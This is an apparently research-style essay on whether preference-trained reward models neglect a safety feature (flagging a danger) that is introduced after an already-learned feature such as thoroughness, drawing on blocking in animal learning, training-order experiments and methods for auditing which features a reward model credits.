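The top row may be the most worrying. Judging whether a warning is needed is plausibly harder than judging whether an answer is thorough, so agreement could well fall when the developers introduce the danger feature. At 70% agreement, the old weight alone makes the reward model too confident, and training corrects this by lowering both weights. The reward model then penalises answers for identifying a danger, even though labellers preferred those answers in most pairs. Shuffling makes the penalty larger, because the first-round pairs keep the weight on thoroughness at 1.39 and the whole correction falls on the new weight.

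### What the training method remembers

Two general theorems describe how much of the starting point remains after training. Both come from work on the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach a particular solution when many fit the data equally well.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, study losses such as squared error, for which finite weights can fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent on a linear model then ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. The first round has a permanent effect because the second starts from the weights it produced. In the squared-error example those weights are (0.88, 0), and the nearest point where the weights add up to 1 is (0.94, 0.06).

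*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018) covers the logistic loss when some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. The weights grow without limit, but their direction (the ratio between them) tends to a value that does not depend on the starting weights. This is the direction of the smallest weights, measured by their sum of squares, that give every pair a margin of at least 1. For second-round pairs alone, those smallest weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the ratio above tends to 1.

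However, convergence can take far longer than anyone trains, and a fixed ratio does not determine the gap. The limit also does not always favour the new feature. If the first-round pairs stay in the data, satisfying them requires a weight of at least 1 on thoroughness. The smallest weights are then 1 for thoroughness and 0 for the new feature, so the new feature's share of the total tends to zero.

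An L2 penalty does remove the effect of the start. The penalised loss has a single lowest point, and training to convergence reaches it from anywhere. On second-round pairs the rest of the update is the same for both weights, so only the penalty acts on the gap:

$$\frac{d(w-u)}{dt} = -\lambda\,(w-u)$$

With a penalty strength λ of 0.01, the gap halves every 69 time units, and both weights end at about 2.0. With λ = 0.0001, the gap halves about every 6,900 units. Developers often train large reward models for only one or a few passes over the data, so the gap may have little time to close.

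Credit can be divided unevenly even when training order has no effect on the final weights. If the loss with λ = 0.01 includes both kinds of pair in equal proportion, the weights converge to about 3.6 on thoroughness and 1.0 on identifying a danger, whichever came first.

Adam changes how fast the late weight grows more than it changes the gap between the two weights. When all the pairs are alike, Adam's rescaling largely offsets the effect of the shrinking error on step size. The late weight then needs about as many steps to reach 1 as it would from scratch, while the old weight grows from 4 to about 5. If the developers keep Adam's running averages from the first round, the late weight moves several times faster than the old one for about the first hundred steps, because it has no history of gradients. But on real data, gradients vary from batch to batch, and this noise also affects the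 rescaling, so Adam probably undoes only part of the slowdown.

### Blocking inside an attention layer

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that the formula (1 − a)^p₁ also describes a process inside some language models. An attention layer lets a language model use what came earlier in its input. In linear attention, a family of designs that need less computation, the layer stores associations in a table that it updates as it processes the input. The simplest designs just add each new association. A design called DeltaNet first looks up what the table already returns and adds only the difference between that and the new association, which makes its update identical to the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

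Qiao defines a blocking index as the fraction of the response to a new cue that earlier training on the old cue removes. For DeltaNet, the index equals 1 − (1 − a)^p₁, where a is the learning rate and p₁ is the number of first-stage pairings. For the simplest designs, it is zero. With a = 0.3 and eight first-stage pairings, DeltaNet's index is 0.942. Simulations at five learning rates matched the formula to within 10⁻⁷.

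This follows algebraically from the update rule, so Qiao also tested trained networks, where it might not have held. The networks had one or two layers and had learned only to recall arbitrary associations. Qiao then presented Kamin's procedure in their input. One test used the direction of the output in one-layer networks. The index was 0.084 for DeltaNet and 0.100 for a related design with an error term, but within 0.002 of zero for three designs without one. A second test, which combined the blocked cue with a cue for a different outcome, gave 0.103 and 0.123 for the designs with an error term, between 0.017 and 0.040 for those without, and 0.014 for softmax attention, the standard kind. Blocking therefore survived training where the update had an error term, but its size is harder to judge because an output's strength can change without its direction changing.

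Qiao warns that the correspondence concerns associations a model forms while reading its input, not the slow learning of its weights. A reward model learns to favor thoroughness through slow learning, so these measurements are not evidence about reward models. Only the algebra carries over, which holds for any linear model that learns from squared error.

The algebra assumes that the representation of two cues together is the sum of their separate representations, which may not be true in reward models. When Qiao rescaled the combined representation to the length of a single cue, the index fell from 0.942 to 0.672. The old cue then predicted only about two thirds of the outcome when both cues were present, which left more error for the new cue to correct. Language models typically rescale their internal states too, so blocking in a reward model could be weaker than the simple formula implies.

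### How reliable blocking is in animals

For decades, blocking seemed to be one of the best-established findings about learning, with reports in humans, rats, rabbits, honey bees and snails. Maes and colleagues ran 15 experiments to try to establish a dependable version of the procedure, and none found a statistically significant effect. The experiments used mice and rats, shocks and food, and laboratories in Belgium and California. For the last one, they registered their plan in advance and used 60 rats to repeat a published experiment, which gave them a better than 90% chance of detecting the published effect. The combined data from all 15 experiments were about eight times as likely if blocking was absent as if it was present.

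Maes and colleagues still think blocking is real, because so many others have found it. They conclude that it depends heavily on conditions researchers do not yet understand, and suspect that journals have published studies that found blocking more readily than studies that did not.

Soto argues in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that most of the failures were to be expected. Ten of the experiments paired cues from the same sense, such as two sounds, and an animal may represent two sounds together as a new thing. What it learned about the first sound then carries over poorly to the combination. Three other experiments produced so little response in the control group that blocking would have been hard to detect. Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) reply in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that other researchers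 have often found blocking with cues from the same sense. The animals in Maes and colleagues' own experiments also showed little sign of treating the combination as new.

Neural networks can also represent a combination of features as something separate from its parts. A reward model might come to treat a thorough answer that identifies a danger as its own type of answer. Thoroughness would then block learning about that type less, but a short warning would still score poorly because it does not belong to the type. Similarly, two of the three theories that Soto simulates predict that animals will respond weakly to the new cue whether or not the old one came first. So even if an experiment on reward models found no blocking, the new feature might still have little weight.

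Cues that appear together from the start also don't compete reliably. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite experiments in which this competition weakened with longer training, or when the cues only loosely predicted the outcome.

This weakens one argument for expecting blocking in reward models, which is that blocking seems to occur in every kind of learner. It doesn't affect the derivations, which are arithmetic about linear models.

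### Is a preference label a ceiling?

Suppose someone has an allergic reaction to one food, and later has the same reaction after eating that food with a second one. If the first reaction was already as severe as the test can measure, the second food may seem harmless even if it is just as harmful as the first.

Beckers, Miller and colleagues (*Reasoning Rats*, 2006) tested whether rats are sensitive to this distinction. They first gave each rat shocks of two strengths, without any cue. They then ran Kamin's procedure with one of the two strengths, using 12 rats in each group. Blocking was clear with the weaker shock and absent with the stronger one. Absolute strength did not explain the difference, because a shock of 0.75 milliamps produced blocking in rats that had previously felt 1.0 milliamps, but not in rats that had felt nothing stronger than 0.75.

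The Rescorla–Wagner rule instead predicts more blocking with stronger shocks, as simulations by Beckers and colleagues showed. Faster learning about the first cue leaves less error to drive learning about the second. In another of their experiments, rats first learned that two other cues together produced the same shock as each did alone. Those rats then showed no blocking, as if they no longer expected a second cause to add anything.

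A preference label records which answer won but not by how much. If labellers always choose the thorough answer in the first round, their agreement cannot rise in the second round, when that answer also identifies a danger. Like the strongest shock, the label is already at its maximum, so the second round gives no evidence on whether danger matters. A careful reasoner would remain undecided, but gradient descent leaves the new feature's weight almost unchanged because the old feature already predicts the choice.

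Below full agreement, the frequency of the choice can do the work of a larger reward. Beckers and colleagues discuss a formula by the psychologist Patricia Cheng that makes the difference precise:

$$\text{power of the new cause} = \frac{P(\text{both}) - P(\text{old alone})}{1 - P(\text{old alone})}$$

If agreement rises from 80% to 95%, the power is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. If it stays at 80%, the power is zero, so a zero weight on identifying a danger fairly reflects the labellers' choices. If it stays at 100%, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, and the data don't justify a low weight. Labels with 100% agreement are therefore the least informative about a feature added later.

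The evidence that rats draw this distinction is weaker than it looks, because Beckers was also the senior researcher behind the 15 failures, some of which closely followed the procedures of *Reasoning Rats*. But the argument about preference labels depends only on the label having a maximum, not on rats being able to reason.

### When to expect neglect

Adding a feature later can matter only if the second round of training starts from the first round's weights. If developers instead go back to the original language model and train on all the pairs together, the model learns every feature in the same round, and the shuffled results above apply. The new feature may still be weak, but that would be because of the mix of pairs.

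The new feature gains weight slowly only if the old feature also favours the same answer in nearly all the new pairs. Suppose the old feature, thoroughness, has a weight of 4. If the safer answer is also the more thorough one in every pair, the new weight takes 175 time units to reach 1. If the two answers are always equally thorough, the old weight adds nothing to the margin and the new weight takes only 2.7 units. Even if the answers are equally thorough in just one pair in twenty, the time falls below 55 units.

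A late feature may receive some credit before its first training pair if the language model represents it similarly to the earlier feature. Suppose the internal directions for thoroughness and for identifying a danger have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.3. A first round of training that raises the score for thoroughness to 4 will also give a bare warning a score of 1.2. This reduces the gap in a conflict pair from 4 to 2.8, so the thorough answer still scores well above the warning.

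These calculations keep the features fixed, but training a whole language model also changes its internal representations. The first round of training could make danger harder to detect, much as Hermann and Lampinen's image networks lost information about shape while learning colour. The weight on danger would then grow even more slowly. The first round could also leave the representation of danger intact, or bring it closer to that of a good answer in general. A linear model cannot predict which of these will happen.

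## What experiments on training order show

### Learning one feature before another

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) examined how the order in which a network learns two features affects its internal representation of them. The simplest network took a string of binary digits as input and had a separate output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The two features were statistically independent. Some networks learned both features at once, while others finished learning one before starting on the other.

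To measure how strongly a network represented a feature, the researchers recorded the activity of its last internal layer for many inputs. They calculated how much of the variation in that activity they could predict from the feature's value alone. By the end of training, the networks computed both features almost perfectly on new inputs, so the measure does not simply reflect accuracy.

In *Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up written for neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. Training the easy feature first changed little, because networks learn it first anyway. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still overtook the hard one soon after training on it began.

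Part of that gap came from the measure, because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways and the feature's final value doesn't predict all the activity involved. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant digits, the gap vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks that had learned both features together. Training order therefore made a difference, and so did frequency. A feature present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. This matters for a feature that represents danger, because most requests are harmless. The feature learned first is not always the stronger one, though, since one type of image network learned colour before shape but represented shape more strongly.

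These results are not yet evidence of neglect. Blocking requires a shared error, but each output had its own labels and its own error, so learning the first feature left the error on the second unchanged. The networks also used both features fully, and a feature with only 5% of the variance can still fully determine an output. When the researchers shifted a network's internal state along the direction for one feature, they could flip that feature's output on every input without changing the other output. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one.

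In another experiment, which is closer to a reward model, the researchers fitted new classifiers to the internal states of trained networks, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. This is expected from the linear model, because two nearly perfect predictors seldom disagree, and gradient descent then favours the one that moves the internal state further. For perfectly correlated features, shares of 50% and 5% would split the credit about ten to one.

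A reward model also fits a linear layer to a network's internal state. If a first round of training enlarged the representation of thoroughness, a second round might favour thoroughness even with a new final layer. But the classifier experiment compared an easy feature with a hard one, so it doesn't show that a feature learned early gains the same advantage over an equally difficult one learned later.

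### What it costs to continue from old weights

Continuing to train from old weights can make a network worse even when the added data contain no new feature. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split a set of images at random into two halves. They trained one network on the first half and then on all the images, and another on all the images from the start. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the first network was less accurate on new images.

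| Model and training method | Accuracy when trained from scratch | Accuracy when continued from the first half |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The deep network lost about four points. Logistic regression, the linear model used in the previous section's derivations, lost less than one, which Ash and Adams do not count as significant. A few passes over the first half were enough to produce the deep network's gap. Penalties on large weights narrowed the gap but did not close it. Some choices of learning rate and batch size closed it, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch, and their final weights bore little relation to the starting weights.

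Warm-starting might make later training go badly, but this is probably a separate problem from blocking. In the networks that continued training, the new images produced much larger gradients than the familiar ones, whereas blocking produces small gradients on the new pairs. The warm-start problem could affect any feature learned late, whether or not it is redundant.

Researchers now study a broader version of the problem called "loss of plasticity", in which a network adapts less well to new data the longer it has trained. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), small language models trained on a repeating cycle of languages eventually began to learn Vietnamese less well. How well they learned it also depended heavily on which language came just before. *CoPeP* (2026), however, compares ways of training protein models on data that arrive year by year,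 and finds that models that continued from earlier weights generally beat models trained on all the data jointly. The best method also replayed old data.

Depth may make the order of learning matter more. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, studied networks that must combine two sources of information. Interfering with learning early in training could permanently impair the networks' ability to combine them. This occurred even in deep linear networks, which stack several linear layers, but not in shallow ones.

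A small change to the bleach example illustrates how this could happen, though Kleinman and colleagues don't make this argument. Suppose each weight is the product of two equal parameters, as in a simple two-layer network. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to its current size. If the second round begins with a weight of 4 on thoroughness and 0.01 on identifying a danger, training multiplies both by the same factor, so the weight on thoroughness stays 400 times as large. In the one-layer model, the ratio slowly approaches 1.

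### What partial resets recover

Ash and Adams found a simple remedy, which they call "shrink and perturb". Before each new round, they multiply every weight by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

Shrinking makes the network less confident about the old examples but mostly keeps its answers the same, so the old and new examples again produce gradients of similar size. In a test that added 1,000 images per round, shrinking with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of starting from scratch each round and made training much faster.

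In the linear bleach example, this remedy would also weaken blocking. With λ = 0.6, the weight on thoroughness falls from 4 to 2.4 before the second round. After 58 units of second-round training, the weights are 3.6 on thoroughness and 1.2 on identifying a danger, instead of 4.6 and 0.6. The weight on identifying a danger is then close to the 1.4 it gets when all the pairs are shuffled together. The thorough answer still scores higher than the short warning, but by 2.4 instead of 4.

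Using the method on a real reward model would be harder, because shrinking every weight towards zero could also damage what the language model learned before it saw any preferences. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports that, when growing small language models into larger ones, shrinking the inherited weights to 0.2 to 0.4 times their original values worked best. But those models then went through further language training, and a set of preference pairs is probably too small to repair the same damage.

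*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) describes two alternatives from earlier work. One penalises distance from the initial weights, which for a reward model would be those of the original language model. The other resets only the last layer or layers. Resetting them would erase the weight on thoroughness but leave any bias in the representation. Ash and Adams found that shrinking only the last layer did not close the gap they had measured.

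### Preference training in two stages

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference objective and then on another, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. They took two objectives from each of four public datasets and trained on them in both orders. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs on which training moved the model towards the preferred answer, compared with the original model, so 50% means no overall change.

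In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, training on harmlessness second worked almost as well for that objective as training on it first. Training on helpfulness first gave 67.3% accuracy on helpfulness and 73.5% on harmlessness. Training on harmlessness next raised harmlessness accuracy to 95.4%, compared with 95.6% when it came first, but lowered helpfulness accuracy to 57.4%. The later objective thus partly overrode the earlier one. The average helpfulness margin still rose, so some pairs must have gained a lot while others became misranked.

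Many of the harmlessness pairs here compared a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. Such pairs give a strong signal that helpfulness doesn't already supply, which the late feature in the bleach example lacks. Developers who can collect such pairs may have little reason to worry that the reward model will neglect safety features added later.

The result for UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by language models, is closer to the worrying case. Training on instruction-following alone gave 84.3% accuracy on honesty, compared with 82.4% from training on honesty alone. Adding honesty as a second stage after instruction-following raised honesty accuracy by just 1.7 points, to 86.0%, so the instruction-following pairs had already taught the model to predict nearly all the honesty preferences that honesty training could teach.

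If a reward model had learned instruction-following first, it would have had little error left to correct on the honesty pairs. It might then score well on honesty without giving honesty any separate credit. The UltraFeedback test can't detect this because its pairs don't systematically compare an honest answer that follows instructions badly with a dishonest one that follows them well.

The final models allow a comparison in which the data are the same and only the order changes:

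| Dataset | Objective | Final accuracy if trained first | Final accuracy if trained second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 87.8% | 87.9% |
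| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Six of the eight objectives did better when they were trained second. The two exceptions are both harmlessness objectives, which is suggestive, but the differences are small and could be due to chance, with at most 1,000 test pairs per objective and only one random seed.

These results provide little evidence about blocking for a more basic reason. DPO measures a model's margins relative to a reference model, and Bhandari and colleagues began the second stage by resetting the reference to the model produced by the first. Every margin in the loss therefore started the second stage at zero, and every pair had its full error of 0.5, however well the model already predicted it. Ordinary continued training of a reward model does not reset the margins in this way.

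In the bleach example, with the reset, 58 units of second-round training would raise the weight on identifying a danger to 2.4 instead of 0.6. The weight on thoroughness would also rise by 2.4, from 4 to 6.4. The late feature would learn at full speed, but the reward model would still score the thorough response higher by 4 in every conflict pair.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the second objective directly opposed the first by comparing the directions of their gradients. The gradients were nearly at right angles in every run, which the researchers take as tentative evidence against direct opposition. The measure may be too insensitive to settle the matter, because the gradients were also nearly at right angles in UltraFeedback, where training on one objective clearly improved the other.

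### Safety first or safety second

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared training orders using their method, MORA, which rewrites training prompts so that one message contains both a dangerous request and an innocent one. A good answer has to refuse the first and help with the second. Training on harmlessness first gave an average score of 86.25%, against 82.09% for helpfulness first.

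That average combines the share of dangerous requests the model handled safely with how often a judge preferred its answers to ordinary requests. The safety score was above 99% in both orders. Nearly all of the difference came from helpfulness, which scored 73.2% when trained second and 64.4% when trained first. So the average favours training safety first only because safety was close to its maximum in either order.

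With plain DPO the ranking reversed. Huang and colleagues also report a run on a mixture of the same two datasets, which makes a rough comparison with joint training possible:

| Plain DPO training | Safe answers to dangerous requests | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Both mixed together | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
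| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |

Safety performance was highest when safety training came last, except for the run trained only on safety, which did better still. This is the opposite of what we would expect if features added later were neglected. It looks like ordinary forgetting, in which later training partly overwrites earlier training.

A model trained on safety after helpfulness still scored about 15 points below one trained on safety alone. Some of that gap could be due to the earlier helpfulness training, but the two objectives also conflict. Training on either one alone made the model worse at the other than before any preference training. A new objective that conflicts with an old one leaves plenty of error to learn from, so the risk of neglect arises when a later feature agrees with the old one.

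### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments fully tests whether features added later are neglected. Lampinen and colleagues controlled the order of learning, but their features were not alternative predictors of the same label. Ash and Adams introduced no new feature. The DPO experiments measured policies instead of reward models, and they did not isolate a redundant feature or test it on conflict pairs.

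Nobody seems to have published a direct test. Such a test would use equal numbers of the two kinds of pair from the bleach example. One kind differs only in thoroughness, and the other, the danger pairs, differs in both features. Three copies of one language model, each with the same new final layer, would train as reward models on the same pairs. One copy would see the danger pairs first, one would see all the pairs shuffled, and one would see the danger pairs last.

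The researchers would then test all three on conflict pairs that none of them had trained on. With unanimous labels and 58 units of training on each set, the simple linear model predicts these results:

| When the danger pairs come | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on identifying the danger | Lead of the thorough answer in a conflict pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Shuffled with the others | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
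| Last | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

All three models score the thorough answer higher, because thoroughness predicts the choice in twice as many pairs. Counting which answer scores higher would therefore show no effect of order. The researchers would have to compare the gap between the scores, and repeat each run with several random seeds to see how much the gap varies by chance.

Training a fourth model would help distinguish blocking from loss of plasticity. Its first round would use the same number of pairs to teach a feature that doesn't vary in the danger pairs, such as politeness. If this model later gives danger a normal weight and the model trained first on thoroughness does not, then thoroughness blocked it. If both give danger a low weight, the more likely cause is loss of plasticity, meaning that any earlier training makes the network learn less well.

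Another set of runs should reverse the order, introducing danger first and thoroughness later. Otherwise, a low weight on danger could simply mean that danger is harder to learn than thoroughness. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training and raise it again for a new round, so the shuffled model's learning rate should rise by the same amount halfway through.

It would also be useful to vary how often labellers agree, because the linear model's predictions for the late feature range from slow growth to a negative weight as agreement changes. If a real reward model matched those predictions, that would be much stronger evidence for the shared-error explanation than a single low weight.

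Cost probably hasn't prevented the experiment, since Bhandari and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 9,000 pairs per stage using a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor. Writing good danger pairs may be the harder part, because the answers in each pair must have no relevant differences except thoroughness and the warning.

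## How to measure which features a reward model credits

In the bleach example, the weight on identifying a danger appears in the formula. A real reward model has billions of parameters and none of them is that weight, so researchers have to infer it from the model's scores or its internal activity. Correlated features can distort the results of every method, though not always in the same way.

### Regressing scores on features

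The cheapest method needs a set of answers, the reward model's score for each, and a measurement of each feature. Lamparth and colleagues define the model's linear reliance on the features as

$$g = \left(E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1} E[\Phi\, r]$$

Here Φ is the list of an answer's feature values, r is its score, and E is an average over the answers in the audit. The second factor is the mean product of each feature with the score, and it measures how strongly the two are related. The first factor, the inverse of the features' second-moment matrix, corrects for how strongly the features are related to each other. The product is one weight per feature, chosen so that the weighted sum of the features predicts the scores as well as possible.

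Suppose a reward model scores thoroughness and nothing else, so r = f₁. Measure both features from their averages, in units that make their average square 1, and let their correlation be 0.95. Then

$$g = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.95\\ 0.95 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.95\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which is correct. But an auditor who only wants to know about danger might leave thoroughness out. The matrix is then just the number 1, and the estimated weight on identifying a danger is 0.95, although its true weight is 0. Nothing about the fit would look suspicious, since danger alone would account for 90% of the variance in the scores.

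If an audit leaves out feature 1, its estimate for feature 2 is w₂ + ρw₁, where w₁ and w₂ are the true weights and ρ is the correlation between the features. This error can make a negative weight look positive. For example, if the true weights are 1 on thoroughness and −0.5 on identifying a danger, and ρ is 0.95, an audit that leaves out thoroughness estimates the weight on identifying a danger as +0.45. A feature added late can end up with a negative weight when labellers agree less in the second round, and this audit would miss it.

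Including thoroughness doesn't help much if it is measured poorly. Adding random error with a tenth of the feature's variance to the measurement changes the estimated weights to 0.49 for thoroughness and 0.48 for danger. A person's or language model's rating of thoroughness probably contains at least that much error, whereas length is easy to count exactly. If the two features are exact copies, the matrix has no inverse, so the method gives no answer.

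Differences between prompts also affect the regression's estimates. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a request about chemicals leaves every margin unchanged, but it raises the estimated weight on warnings, because warnings are more common in answers to those requests. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the features removes this error.

Lamparth and colleagues stress that linear reliance depends on the list of features and the audit data as well as the model. Two careful audits of the same reward model can therefore disagree, and neither necessarily describes the answers that a trained policy will later produce.

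### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount the winnings rise when that member joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. For a reward model, the features are the members and the expected score is the winnings.

A model needs a value for every feature, so the method has to fill in the features it has not yet included. The conditional version fills them in with values that usually accompany those of the included features. The interventional version draws values from the whole dataset, regardless of the included features' values.

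*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this choice matters. Suppose feature 1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, feature 2 always equals feature 1, and the score is the value of feature 1. An answer with both features scores 1 and the average score is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide between the two features.

| Order of joining | Conditional credit (feature 1, feature 2) | Interventional credit (feature 1, feature 2) |
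|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Feature 2, then feature 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Average | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |

In the conditional version, if feature 2 is 1, feature 1 must also be 1, so learning feature 2 immediately raises the expected score and feature 2 gets the credit. The interventional version doesn't use feature 2 to infer feature 1, so feature 2 gets no credit in either order.

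The interventional version measures how much the score would change if someone changed this feature and left the others alone. The conditional version measures how much knowing this feature helps an observer predict the score. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each is right for some purposes. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the top features to their averages. This lowered the predicted risk far more when they used the interventional ranking than when they used the conditional one. But when they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking found more of the 40. The model ignored some of the correlated genes because it was trained with an L1 penalty, and the conditional version still gave those genes some credit.

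For a late safety feature, the conditional version would be falsely reassuring, because it would give danger half the credit in a reward model whose output doesn't depend on danger. The interventional version also matches the definition of credit in a linear model. Chen and colleagues note that feature i then receives its weight times its distance from the average, so its credit differs between two answers by wᵢdᵢ.

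The usual objection to interventional values is that they rely on unrealistic inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of these methods, cites risk management researchers who prefer the conditional version for this reason. In the example above, the interventional version requires the score of an answer with feature 1 but not feature 2, and the data contains no such answer. This objection is weaker for reward models, because training a policy against the score may well produce such answers, such as a thorough one that never mentions the chlorine gas.

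### Rewriting the answer

Both methods require changing one feature without changing the others. A language reward model takes text as input, so changing a feature means writing a different answer.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of answers, each labeled for whether it has some attribute, and instructs a language model to rewrite them with the attribute reversed and nothing else changed. The output is the attribute's average effect on the score. The simplest alternative is to subtract the average score of answers without the attribute from the average score of answers with it. This is the most extreme case of the omitted-feature error, because it leaves out every other feature.

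Language models asked to rewrite a text also correct spelling, tidy the formatting and smooth the tone, even when told not to. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. A reward model gave one of these reviews −7.6 and a version rewritten to start with a consonant −5.6. The rewriter had also corrected the typing errors, so the 2-point difference does not isolate the effect of the opening vowel.

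To correct this, the researchers rewrite the answer again, restoring the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites instead of comparing one with the original. The second rewrite of the review starts with a vowel, has no typing errors and scores −5.6, the same as the first, so the estimated effect is zero. As the researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the estimates from a single rewrite and from the simple difference in averages moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

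The correction provably works if the unintended changes are the same whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. The first assumption is doubtful for warnings, because adding a warning usually makes an answer longer and a little more thorough, and removing one does the reverse. The second rewrite therefore doesn't cancel these changes.

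Suppose the true weights are 4.6 on thoroughness and 0.6 on identifying a danger, as in the linear example after two rounds of training. If the version with the warning is also more thorough by 0.1, the method gives 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1.06 for the warning, almost twice the true weight. This error grows with the old feature's weight, so the method overestimates the new feature's weight most when the new feature is most neglected.

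Reber and colleagues also distinguish between the effect of removing an attribute from answers that have it and the effect of adding it to answers that lack it. The two effects can differ a lot. After the second round of labelling, nearly every answer with a warning is also thorough, so a researcher who removes warnings from those answers learns little about how the reward model scores a short warning on its own.

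Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, which is cheap enough to do routinely. But there is no perfect rewrite to compare against, so judging a rewrite's quality still requires reading it.

### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

The methods so far require the auditor to choose the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that instead learns features from a model's internal activity. It approximates the model's internal state h as a sum of many directions dᵢ, each multiplied by an activation zᵢ that is zero for most texts. A person, or more often another language model, then reads the texts that activate each feature and names it.

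Substituting the autoencoder's approximation into the reward model's final weighted sum, r = w·h + b, gives

$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

so each feature's contribution is its activation times a fixed number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, calls this number the feature's reward alignment, and proposes the decomposition without yet having tested it. One risk is that an autoencoder may reproduce most of the internal state and still lose the small part that affects the score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, therefore add a penalty for errors along the direction w when they train theirs.

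Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the approximation by building the autoencoder into the reward model. Their design, SARM, cuts a language model off at half its depth, attaches the autoencoder there and computes the score directly from its features:

$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

This is the two-feature model from the bleach example, extended to tens of thousands of features. A SARM model scored 73.6 on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2, and the best conventional open model in the comparison scored 72.5, so the design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

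Zhang and colleagues then tested whether they could change how the model scores safety. They chose the feature whose activity best distinguished preferred from rejected answers in a set of safety pairs, and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for safe answers to safety-related prompts, but hardly changed for unsafe answers to the same prompts or for answers to other prompts.

The score is a weighted sum, so raising a feature's weight has to change the score wherever that feature is active. The test therefore shows only that the feature is active on safe answers and mostly inactive elsewhere, not what the feature represents. The researchers chose the feature by its correlation with safety, so a feature that detects apologetic phrasing could pass if safe answers tend to apologise. The feature names are also imprecise. For example, one feature labelled "ethical considerations" responds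 to a stock closing line that invites further questions.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how large such a mistake can be. They trained an autoencoder on a language model's internal activity as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers to reasoning problems. They measured the separation between the two groups with a silhouette score, where 0 means no separation and 1 means two perfectly distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and 0.79 with only the features that best separated the groups.

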